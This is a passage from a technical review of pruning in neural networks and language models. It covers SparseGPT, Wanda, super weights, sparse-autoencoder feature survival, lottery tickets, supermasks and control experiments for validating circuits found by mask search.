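|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 97.80 | 31.58 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 |

Magnitude pruning ruined the largest model, while SparseGPT removed the same number of weights without worsening its score on this test. The lack of retraining can't fully explain the collapse, since Frantar and Alistarh note that smaller vision models usually lose little performance after 50% magnitude pruning.

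In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) attributed magnitude pruning's failure to unusually large activations. Dettmers and colleagues had found that once language models reach about 6 billion parameters, a few entries in their internal vectors become about 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing these entries badly damages the model's predictions. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the next neuron, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes 1, yet magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight first. These outliers may not explain every case, however, because performance also collapsed in OPT-1.3B, which is well below 6 billion parameters.

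Not every pretrained transformer is this fragile. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which magnitude pruning removed 30 to 50% of the weights, with no retraining, before performance fell sharply.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

SparseGPT treats each layer as a separate problem. It runs a sample of text through the model, records the layer's inputs *X*, and looks for a mask *M* and adjusted weights *Ŵ* that keep the layer's output close to the original:

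minimise ‖*WX* − (*M* ⊙ *Ŵ*)*X*‖²

Here ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. This error is quadratic in the weights, so Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula gives exactly how much removing one weight increases the error, and the best adjustment to the others. The score for a weight *w* on input *j* is *w*²/[*H*⁻¹]*jj*, with *H* = *XX*ᵀ. But each output neuron loses different weights, so it would need its own matrix inverse at every step, which is far too slow. SparseGPT therefore goes through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached, so all neurons can share one series of inverses. It pruned OPT-175B in about four hours on a single GPU.

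Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, leaves out the adjustment. Removing the weight *Wᵢⱼ* alone changes output *i* by *Wᵢⱼxⱼ* on each token. Squaring this change, adding it up over all the tokens and taking the square root gives Wanda's score:

score = |*Wᵢⱼ*| · ‖*Xⱼ*‖

where ‖*Xⱼ*‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input *j*. SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of this if one ignores the cross terms. Sun and colleagues point out that Wanda is essentially Optimal Brain Damage with the layer's output in place of the training loss. It ranks weights only against others feeding the same output neuron and removes the same fraction from each neuron. The next table gives their perplexities for the LLaMA models, again on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity.

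| Model | Intact | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

A further experiment on LLaMA 7B supports the explanation based on input size. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude only against others on the same input, perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86. All the weights in such a group share the same input, so input size cannot distort their ranking. Much of the damage from ordinary magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights whose inputs differed greatly in size.

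Wanda keeps the surviving weights at their original values, as circuit discovery does, whereas SparseGPT adjusts them to compensate for the removed weights. Wanda's masks are therefore easier to interpret as parts of the original model.

Wanda can fail too. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), pruning with Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68.

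### Results since Wanda

Newer importance scores have improved little on Wanda at moderate sparsity. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares published pruning methods on LLaMA 7B. At 40% sparsity, perplexity rose from 5.68 in the intact model to 6.39 with Wanda, 6.32 with SparseGPT and 6.21 with RIA, one of the best newer methods. Magnitude pruning raised it to 8.59. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy on seven tasks was 55.2% with Wanda and 56.1% with RIA, compared with 60.4% for the intact model. *ROSE* (2026), which changes the order in which SparseGPT removes weights, achieved lower perplexity than SparseGPT on LLaMA-2 models at 70% sparsity.

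The large gains have come at extreme sparsity, from methods that reintroduce training. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), removing 90% of OPT-125M's weights gave a perplexity of 4,333 with Wanda, 6,987 with SparseGPT and 79.84 with the paper's own method, ETAPS. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), SparseGPT took 15 minutes to remove 95% of LLaMA-2 7B's weights and left a perplexity of 5,619. BEST, which prunes gradually while training on 524 million tokens, reached 13.48 at the same sparsity. Because BEST retrains the surviving weights, the one-step results at 50% sparsity or less are more useful for locating a behaviour in the original model.

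### Super weights

In extreme cases, a single weight can matter more than thousands of other large weights combined. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 70% to 35%. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

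These weights are called super weights. Llama-7B's super weight is in an early MLP layer, where it multiplies a large activation to produce an enormous one. The residual stream then carries this value through the rest of the model, at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring only the enormous activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects the model in some other way.

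Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, by looking for spikes in both the input and the output of the same MLP matrix. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. They then zeroed the largest weights in five other models, which had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, since weight size does not identify them.

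Super weights seem to be rarer in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports a small test that zeroed the candidate weights in several such models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently. Some of the candidates had appeared as spikes on one demonstration prompt, but those spikes disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts.

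A super weight would pass a test of necessity for almost any behaviour, because almost everything fails without it. Whether it shows up in a circuit search depends on the value that replaces its enormous activation. Zero ablation would make the weight look vital to every task. Using the mean or the value from a contrasting prompt would barely change the activation, so the weight would look irrelevant. Neither result is evidence about the behaviour under study.

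### What pruning does to features

Perplexity measures how well a pruned model predicts text, but not what has changed inside it. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features of three small models before and after pruning, at sparsities up to 60%. They trained one autoencoder on the intact model's activations and another on the pruned model's. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

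| Model and pruning | Perplexity, intact → pruned | All features surviving | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 52.1% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 66.9% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 30.6% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
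| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 51.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 71.1% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

On Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude pruning broke the model, while Wanda left it damaged but working. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda did better in every model, but in their figures for Gemma 3 1B it did worse than magnitude pruning at 20, 30 and 40% sparsity. It still preserved more of that model's features.

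Their most surprising finding is that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. They sorted features into fifths by how often each was active, and in 11 of 17 conditions survival fell with every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. They suggest that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because these share many weights with other features.

The survival figures have a serious weakness, however. Two autoencoders trained on the same model, whether intact or pruned, shared only 1.1 to 3.9% of their features by the same test when they started from different random values (seeds). Pruning half a model is very unlikely to change its features less than retraining the autoencoder does. The comparisons between intact and pruned models probably used the same seed, so both dictionaries began from the same random directions. Rare features get fewer updates during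 training, so they would stay closer to those directions and match more often, regardless of what pruning had done to the model. Comparing intact and pruned models across different seeds could test this.

Reusing one autoencoder avoids the matching problem. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B still worked after Wanda removed half the weights, with a slight loss in quality. Borobia and colleagues found the same for Gemma 3 1B at 50% sparsity, where an existing autoencoder left only 2.4% of the variation in the activations unexplained, up from 1.1% before pruning. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, so an autoencoder can apparently reconstruct a layer's activations well even when the model no longer works.

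Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features were the ones the model relied on. They zeroed each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two groups had almost the same effect, with average KL divergences of 0.695 and 0.696 in the intact Gemma 3 1B and a difference of at most 1.2% in any model.

This result may reflect the test more than the features. Zeroing a feature involved replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which missed about 37% of the variation in that model. Only 64 of the autoencoder's 9,216 features are active on any one token, so zeroing a given feature usually changes nothing. Most of the measured 0.7 is therefore probably reconstruction error, which both groups share and which could hide a real difference between them. The experiment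 does support the narrower claim that a feature's survival is no evidence of its causal importance.

### Uneven damage

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular inputs. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by Hooker and colleagues, compares groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers and identifies the images for which the two groups' most common labels differ. Using groups instead of single networks reduces the chance that a disagreement comes from one unlucky training run. Overall accuracy stayed similar, but the disagreements were concentrated among atypical or noisy images and cases that were rare in the training data.

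Language models show the same kind of unevenness. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B so that two of every four neighbouring weights were zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 70.29% to 69.11%. Accuracy fell from 43.94% to 39.25% on a set of difficult science questions, but rose from 75.59% to 80.92% on predicting the last word of a passage. They caution that single-task scores are noisy. The *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin et al., 2023) found that deleting small weights hurt harder tasks more, and that further training on those tasks did not fully repair the damage. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin et al., 2023) found that removing more than about 30% of the weights noticeably reduced recall of facts from training, whereas models could lose 60 to 70% and still use information given in the prompt.

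This need not contradict the finding that rare features survive best, because a rare feature is not the same as a rare case. A feature is a direction in one layer's activations, and it can survive even if the later weights that turn it into an answer do not. An unusual image may also depend on an uncommon combination of frequent features, and frequent features survived worst. Borobia and colleagues advise people who want to preserve safety-relevant features to check how often those features are active, since rare ones should survive. Given the doubts about their matching test, checking the behaviour itself would be safer.

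### Importance depends on the scoring data

Wanda's formula shows how a weight can be unimportant on average but essential to one behaviour. Suppose two weights of equal size feed the same neuron. One receives an input of 0.5 on every token. The other receives 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Over general text, their root-mean-square inputs are 0.5 and 0.1, so Wanda would delete the second weight before the first. Yet on the rare tokens where it is active, the second weight contributes 20 times as much as the first.

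Frantar and Alistarh scored weights on 128 passages of web text, about 262,000 tokens in all. If a model does something only after a particular password, such a sample will almost certainly not contain the password, and a weight that is active only after the password will score zero. Pruning with general text might therefore remove a rare behaviour by accident. This would be unreliable, because the behaviour may also depend on weights that are active on ordinary text.

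Circuit researchers usually score parts on prompts for one task, but a part that ranks high may matter just as much to other tasks, as Li and Subramani's coarser circuits did. Finding parts that are specific to a behaviour requires scoring them on both task prompts and general text. The general text must include examples of any rare behaviours worth keeping, or parts used only for those behaviours will look safe to delete.

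## Control experiments: shuffled masks, reset weights and random networks

A pruning method always returns some subnetwork, whether or not the parts it keeps are special. To test whether they are, researchers shuffle the mask, replace the weights with new random ones, or run the same search on an untrained network. If the control works just as well, the particular parts did not matter. Pruning researchers developed several of these controls during debates about lottery tickets, and interpretability researchers later used similar ones to test circuits.

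### Lottery tickets

Pruned networks had usually done worse when engineers retrained them from new random weights than when they kept the trained ones. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried a third option, the weights the network had started with. Their procedure was:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example 20% of those that remain.
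4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

The lottery ticket hypothesis states that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 21% of the original weights after seven rounds.

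In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, the ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Tickets stayed at least as accurate as the full network down to about 3.6% of the weights. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. These networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy fell below the full network's at 21% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best tickets beat the full networks by more than 3 percentage points.

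Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, studied what made the starting weights special. The same small networks trained about as well from new random values as from the original ones if each weight kept its original sign. Even giving all the surviving weights in a layer the same magnitude worked, as long as they kept their signs.

The hypothesis held up less well in larger networks. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that the winning ticket's advantage over the same mask with new weights depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 80% of the weights removed from a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a small learning rate of 0.01, the winning ticket reached 90.92% accuracy and the version with new weights reached 89.71%. At the usual rate of 0.1, both did better and the gap almost disappeared,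 with accuracies of 91.83% and 91.69%.

The standard remedy is to reset the weights to their values from shortly after training starts. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, explain that deeper networks have an unstable early phase in which separate runs from the same weights can end in different solutions. Resetting to a point after this phase works much better. For ResNet-20, they reset to epoch 7.5 of 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

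The evidence therefore supports the original hypothesis for small networks and a weaker version for larger ones, in which winning tickets appear only after some training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. Because a ticket has to be retrained, finding one does not show where a behaviour is located in the trained network.

### Retraining from fresh weights

Liu and colleagues also challenged the broader assumption that pruning is valuable because it picks out important trained weights. They took the pruned architectures from several published methods and trained them from new random weights. The table compares this with fine-tuning, in which the surviving weights start from their trained values and are trained a little more. The networks with new weights were trained for longer than usual, so that their training used about as much computation as the full network's.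 On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, this meant at most twice as many epochs.

| Network and dataset | Parts removed | Fine-tuned | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Some filters | 72.56% | 73.03% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of channels | 68.62% | 71.18% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 60% of channels | 72.46% | 72.91% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of single weights | 92.35% | 91.55% |
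| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.09% | 74.91% |

When the methods removed whole filters or channels, keeping the trained weights gave no advantage over training the pruned network from new weights. This is less surprising when a method removes half the channels in every layer, because the remaining architecture is the same whichever half it removes. Training that architecture from new weights therefore tests only the number of channels per layer. When the methods removed individual weights, fine-tuning the trained weights gave better results on ImageNet than training from new ones.

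Others disputed the finding that filter-pruned networks learn as well from new weights as from inherited ones. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned ResNet-34 for only 20 epochs at a fixed, low learning rate. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) fine-tuned it for 90 epochs with a decaying rate, and the inherited weights then did better than new ones. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) found that fine-tuning had a large advantage in MobileNetV2, a compact network, and suggested that pruned VGG and ResNet models are big enough to learn well from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also compared the two methods and found that fine-tuning generally did better, by a significant margin on ImageNet.

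So inherited weights probably do help, but the dispute shows that retraining can hide much of their effect. Two groups drew opposite conclusions about the same pruned network because they retrained it on different schedules.

### Shuffled masks and corrupted data

A mask over single weights holds more information than a channel count because it also specifies which neurons remain connected. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether that extra information was useful. They studied three ways of choosing a subnetwork to train from its starting weights: SNIP, the slope-based score described earlier; GraSP, which is designed to preserve gradient size; and lottery tickets pruned in one round.

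One test gave the pruning methods images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. Another randomly shuffled each mask's ones and zeros within its layer, which destroys the pattern of connections but preserves the number of remaining weights in each layer. Neither change reduced the final accuracy.

If only the number of weights per layer matters, a formula should do as well as a pruning method. Su and colleagues wrote one by hand. In a ResNet with *L* layers, the fraction of weights that layer *l* keeps is proportional to

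(*L* − *l* + 1)² + (*L* − *l* + 1)

with a separate fixed fraction for the final linear layer. With four layers, the formula gives fractions in the ratio 10 : 6 : 3 : 1, so early layers keep the most. They then chose the weights within each layer at random and called the results random tickets. These are the accuracies for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the weights removed:

| Method | Accuracy |
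|---|---|
| Full network | 94.62% |
| SNIP | 91.20% |
| GraSP | 91.80% |
| Lottery ticket, one round | 91.37% |
| Random ticket | 91.60% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 93.02% |
| Learning-rate rewinding, pruned using half the data | 92.03% |
| Learning-rate rewinding, surviving weights shuffled | 91.29% |

Learning-rate rewinding, a method in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), prunes a trained network by magnitude, then retrains the surviving weights from their trained values on the original learning-rate schedule. It was the only method in the table that clearly beat the random tickets. It lost that advantage when Su and colleagues shuffled the surviving weights within each layer, so this method does depend on which weight has which value.

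Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. They applied SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning before training, and found that shuffling the masks within layers or drawing new starting weights left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The same changes reduced accuracy when they applied magnitude pruning after training. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) offer a partial explanation. They found that randomising the mask or the values hardly changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer.

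Su and colleagues tested lottery tickets under different conditions from Frankle and Carbin, so their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. They trained larger networks with a learning rate of 0.1 and reset the weights to their initial values. Liu and colleagues had also found no advantage under those conditions.

SNIP's score could still be useful for circuits despite these failures, because SNIP scores a network before training, when it has no behaviours to locate, and circuit researchers do not retrain what they find. But the lesson about layers still applies, since a circuit might beat a random set of parts only because the search drew more parts from the right layers. A fairer comparison is with random sets that have as many parts in each layer as the circuit does.

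### A search that passes

Arora and Teuscher blame the failures on scores that rate each weight separately and so ignore interactions between weights. Their alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, trains the network briefly, freezes its weights and learns a probability of keeping each one, using random gates much like the hard concrete gates described earlier. The best version minimises the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and full networks. The search then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and resumes training.

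The study used three controls: shuffling the mask within layers, drawing new starting weights, and inverting the scores to keep the least probable weights. The real masks beat all three, most clearly at high sparsity. The study tested new starting weights only on a version of the method that searches before any training, because resetting weights to random values makes little sense once training has begun. Most of the pruning methods compared kept similar fractions of weights in each layer, so the advantage probably came from the choice of individual weights.

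For ResNet-20 at 99.3% sparsity, Concrete Ticket Search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while the standard lottery ticket procedure with early resetting reached 68.3% in 95 minutes. At 98.2% sparsity, the standard procedure was more accurate, at 83.5% compared with 81.7%. Both methods were well below the full network's 92.1% at these sparsities, and Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method cannot yet match the standard one at sparsities where tickets lose no accuracy.

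This search closely resembles Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method for finding circuits. So there is good evidence that learned masks can carry real information about individual weights. But some of this information may come from the search itself.

### Supermasks: choosing a mask is a form of training

Suppose a neuron has three inputs with random weights of 0.9, −0.4 and −0.6, and all three inputs equal 1. A mask that keeps the first two weights gives an output of 0.5. Keeping the first and third gives 0.3, and keeping the last two gives −1. The mask changes what the neuron computes without changing the value of any weight it keeps. In a network with millions of weights, a mask can produce very complicated functions this way.

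Zhou and colleagues found that lottery ticket networks usually trained better when the pruned weights were held at zero than when they were held at their starting values. This seems to be because most of the pruned weights had already been shrinking during training. Setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction, so the mask unintentionally had some of the same effect as training.

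Zhou and colleagues then left the weights untrained. A random network classifies handwritten digits correctly about 10% of the time. Applying a mask from ordinary magnitude pruning to the untrained weights raised accuracy to nearly 40%. Keeping only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80%, and training the mask directly raised it to 95.3%. Rescaling the surviving weights and giving those in each layer the same magnitude raised it to 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. They called these masks supermasks. Unlike a lottery ticket, a supermask works without training the weights afterwards.

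Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. After each batch of examples, it updates all the scores, including those of the unused weights:

new score = old score − *α* · *w* · *x* · ∂*L*/∂*v*

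Here *w* is the weight, *x* is the output of the neuron it comes from, *v* is the input of the neuron it leads to, and *α* is the learning rate. The product *w* · *x* · ∂*L*/∂*v* is the slope of the loss with respect to a gate on the weight, the same quantity that SNIP uses as an importance score. Calculating it once gives an estimate of which weights matter, and applying it repeatedly trains the network.

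Edge-popup found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights. The weights in each layer had the same magnitude and random signs. The subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same accuracy as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Masks worked best when they kept 30 to 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. Accuracy also improved when the random network was wider, even if the subnetwork stayed the same size.

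The number of possible masks limits how much of a behaviour a search can create just by choosing what to keep. There are roughly 2 to the power of 60 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, so the mask can hold up to about 60 million bits of information about the task. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found in GPT-2 small is one of about 2 to the power of 700 sets of that size, so it can hold at most about 700 bits. A search for a small circuit is therefore much less able to create a behaviour instead of finding one, though a narrow task may not need many bits.

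Searching for a mask also works better in a trained network than in a random one. In *Piggyback* (2018), Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik adapted a single trained network to several new tasks by learning a separate weight mask for each. The masked network could perform tasks that the original did not. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model performs it the same way, or at all.

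### Repeating the search on a random model

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) addresses this problem in a study of whether networks divide a task into parts. In one task, a network sees four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network must pick the image that breaks this rule. The network could use separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or learn the combination as a single pattern.

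Lepori and colleagues froze each trained network and learned a mask that selected a subnetwork able to judge one property, such as "inside". If the network had a separate detector for that property, the subnetwork should do better on problems that depend on "inside" than on problems that depend on "touching". Deleting the subnetwork from the full network should hurt performance on the "inside" problems and mostly preserve it on the "touching" problems. Most of their results followed this pattern, in two image networks and a small language model, BERT-Small.

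The researchers then repeated the search on networks with random weights. The search still found subnetworks that could judge one property and not the other, so the first test alone could not show what a network had learned. Deletion gave a different pattern. In the random ResNet-50s, deleting the subnetwork reduced performance on everything to chance. In random BERT-Small models, it often left the model able to judge the target property but damaged its performance on the other one.

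The control also weakened some of the positive findings. For three of the six properties tested in ResNet-50, the results from trained networks did not differ significantly from those of random ones: the two properties in the inside-and-touching task and the number of shapes in another task.

The comparison may have favoured the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings for each trained network partly by how well deletion produced the expected pattern, then reused those settings on the random networks without retuning them. A search tuned for random networks might have produced more convincing false detectors.

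### A circuit for a nonsense task

A random network is a weak control if a trained one has more useful components for pruning to select. Searching a trained model for a behaviour it does not have is a stricter test. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that pruning weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero, gives small, readable circuits for narrow tasks. An interpretability researcher replicated this work in February 2026 and confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller than those of ordinary models and looked interpretable. The researcher also ran the stricter test on these sparse models.

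One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. A circuit of about 10 nodes (single units such as neurons) was enough for this. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy.

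The real task needed fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But a 30-node circuit is still small, and without the comparison researchers might have mistaken it for a discovery. The task used only ten names, so even an arbitrary choice between two answers for each name takes just ten bits to specify. The model had also already learned to distinguish male from female names, so the search probably only had to connect that information to different words.

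Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase to the name. After pruning, it attended evenly to all tokens, which worked only because the remaining nodes responded to names and little else. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so calling it a question detector would describe the pruned model but not the full one.

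A third test used a simplified version of indirect object identification. After "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right answer is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. But many of the 77 successful searches, run with different random seeds, produced circuits that got almost all of the same-gender prompts wrong.

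These tests set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore don't show how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits would fail.

### Replies and repairs

The researcher concluded that the pruning algorithm was at fault and that the tests provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile, because a model could have simple internal mechanisms even if this search often misses them. The researcher also warned more generally against judging circuits only by size and accuracy, since a search that optimises those two numbers will favour shortcuts.

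One shortcut involves normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size. Suppose ten components each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the model adds unrelated content of size 10 at right angles to it. The total has a size of about 10.05, so the signal for the right answer is about 0.1 after normalisation. If pruning leaves only one of the ten components and none of the unrelated content, the vector has a size of 0.1, and normalisation raises it to 1. This is ten times the full model's normalised signal, although only a tenth of the original signal remains. Freezing the normalisation means still dividing by 10.05, as in the full model, which gives about 0.01.

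Freezing made the circuits much larger for the same accuracy, which suggests that the search had been using this shortcut. But it did not reliably fix generalisation. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the circuits improved in the larger model and got worse in the smaller one.

Another proposal is for the search to delete a different random selection of the parts outside the circuit each time, rather than all of them. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three parts, 3, −3 and 1. The full model outputs 1, but a search for a circuit that outputs 4 can succeed by deleting the −3. A large model has many such cancellations for a search to exploit. With random deletions, the −3 will sometimes be present and the false circuit will fail. A stricter version has an adversary choose the selection that does the most damage.

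The adversary needs limits, because it could break even a genuine circuit by exploiting small random effects on each prompt. One suggested rule is to make it use the same selection for a whole batch of prompts. The method would also penalise circuits that leave out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as those in GPT-2 small.

### Controls for a claimed circuit

No single control detects all these failures. Deleting the circuit from the full model is the most direct check for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the other controls help distinguish a real circuit with backups from an artefact of the search.

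| Control | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| Compare with random sets that have the same number of parts in each layer | The circuit works only because it draws on the right layers |
| Run the same search, with its own tuning, on a random network | The search could have built the same result without anything the model learned |
| Search the trained model for a nonsense task | The search can make an equally small circuit for almost any narrow task |
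| Test on prompts where rival rules give different answers | The circuit follows a different rule from the model |
| Repeat the search with different seeds | The result depends on chance |
| Compare activations and attention in the circuit and the full model | Parts changed their role after pruning |
| Freeze the normalisation | Rescaling made a weak signal look strong |
| Delete random or adversarial selections of the other parts | The circuit depends on one convenient set of deletions |
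| Delete the circuit from the full model, and check other behaviours too | The model does not need these parts, or needs them for everything |

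## Proofs and repeated searches: how many subnetworks do the same job

The control experiments showed that a mask search can produce a subnetwork for a task the network never learned. When the network has learned the task, several subnetworks may be able to do it. Proofs about random networks help explain why, and researchers who repeated their searches on trained networks found many such subnetworks.

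### The strong lottery ticket theorem

After their supermask experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, performs as well as a trained network. This is the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved it for fully connected networks with ReLU activations.

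The theorem concerns a target network of depth *l* and a random network of depth 2*l*, whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. If the random network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* some mask over its weights brings its output within *ε* of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. The mask keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor. The theorem applies to targets in which no layer lengthens the vector it receives and no weight in a layer with *n* inputs is larger than 1/√*n*.

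Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.3. The random network has many paths from that input to the output, each through one hidden neuron, with a weight *a* into the neuron and a weight *u* out of it. Because ReLU blocks negative values, positive and negative inputs need separate paths. A path with *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5 works for positive inputs, and one with *a* = −0.5 and *u* = −0.6 works for negative inputs. The mask keeps these two paths and removes the rest. With enough hidden neurons, suitable paths almost certainly exist for every weight in the target. Imitating one target layer takes two random layers, so the random network is twice as deep as the target.

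This proof needs a very wide network because it relies on finding single paths that happen to have the right value. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) adds up several paths instead. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being within 0.001 of 0.3, so finding a good one takes about 1,000 tries. But 20 random numbers have about a million subsets, and on average roughly 450 of them sum to within 0.001 of 0.3. The subset-sum problem is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. A theorem by Lueker shows that a constant multiple of log(1/*ε*) random numbers is enough, with high probability, to get within *ε* of every target between −0.5 and 0.5.

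Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) also independently reduced the width in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*. The table follows Pensia and colleagues' comparison for a target of width *d*.

| Proof | Width of the random network grows as | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | *d*⁵*l*²/*ε*², ignoring logarithms | Uniform |
| Orseau and colleagues | *d*² log(*dl*) | Hyperbolic distribution |
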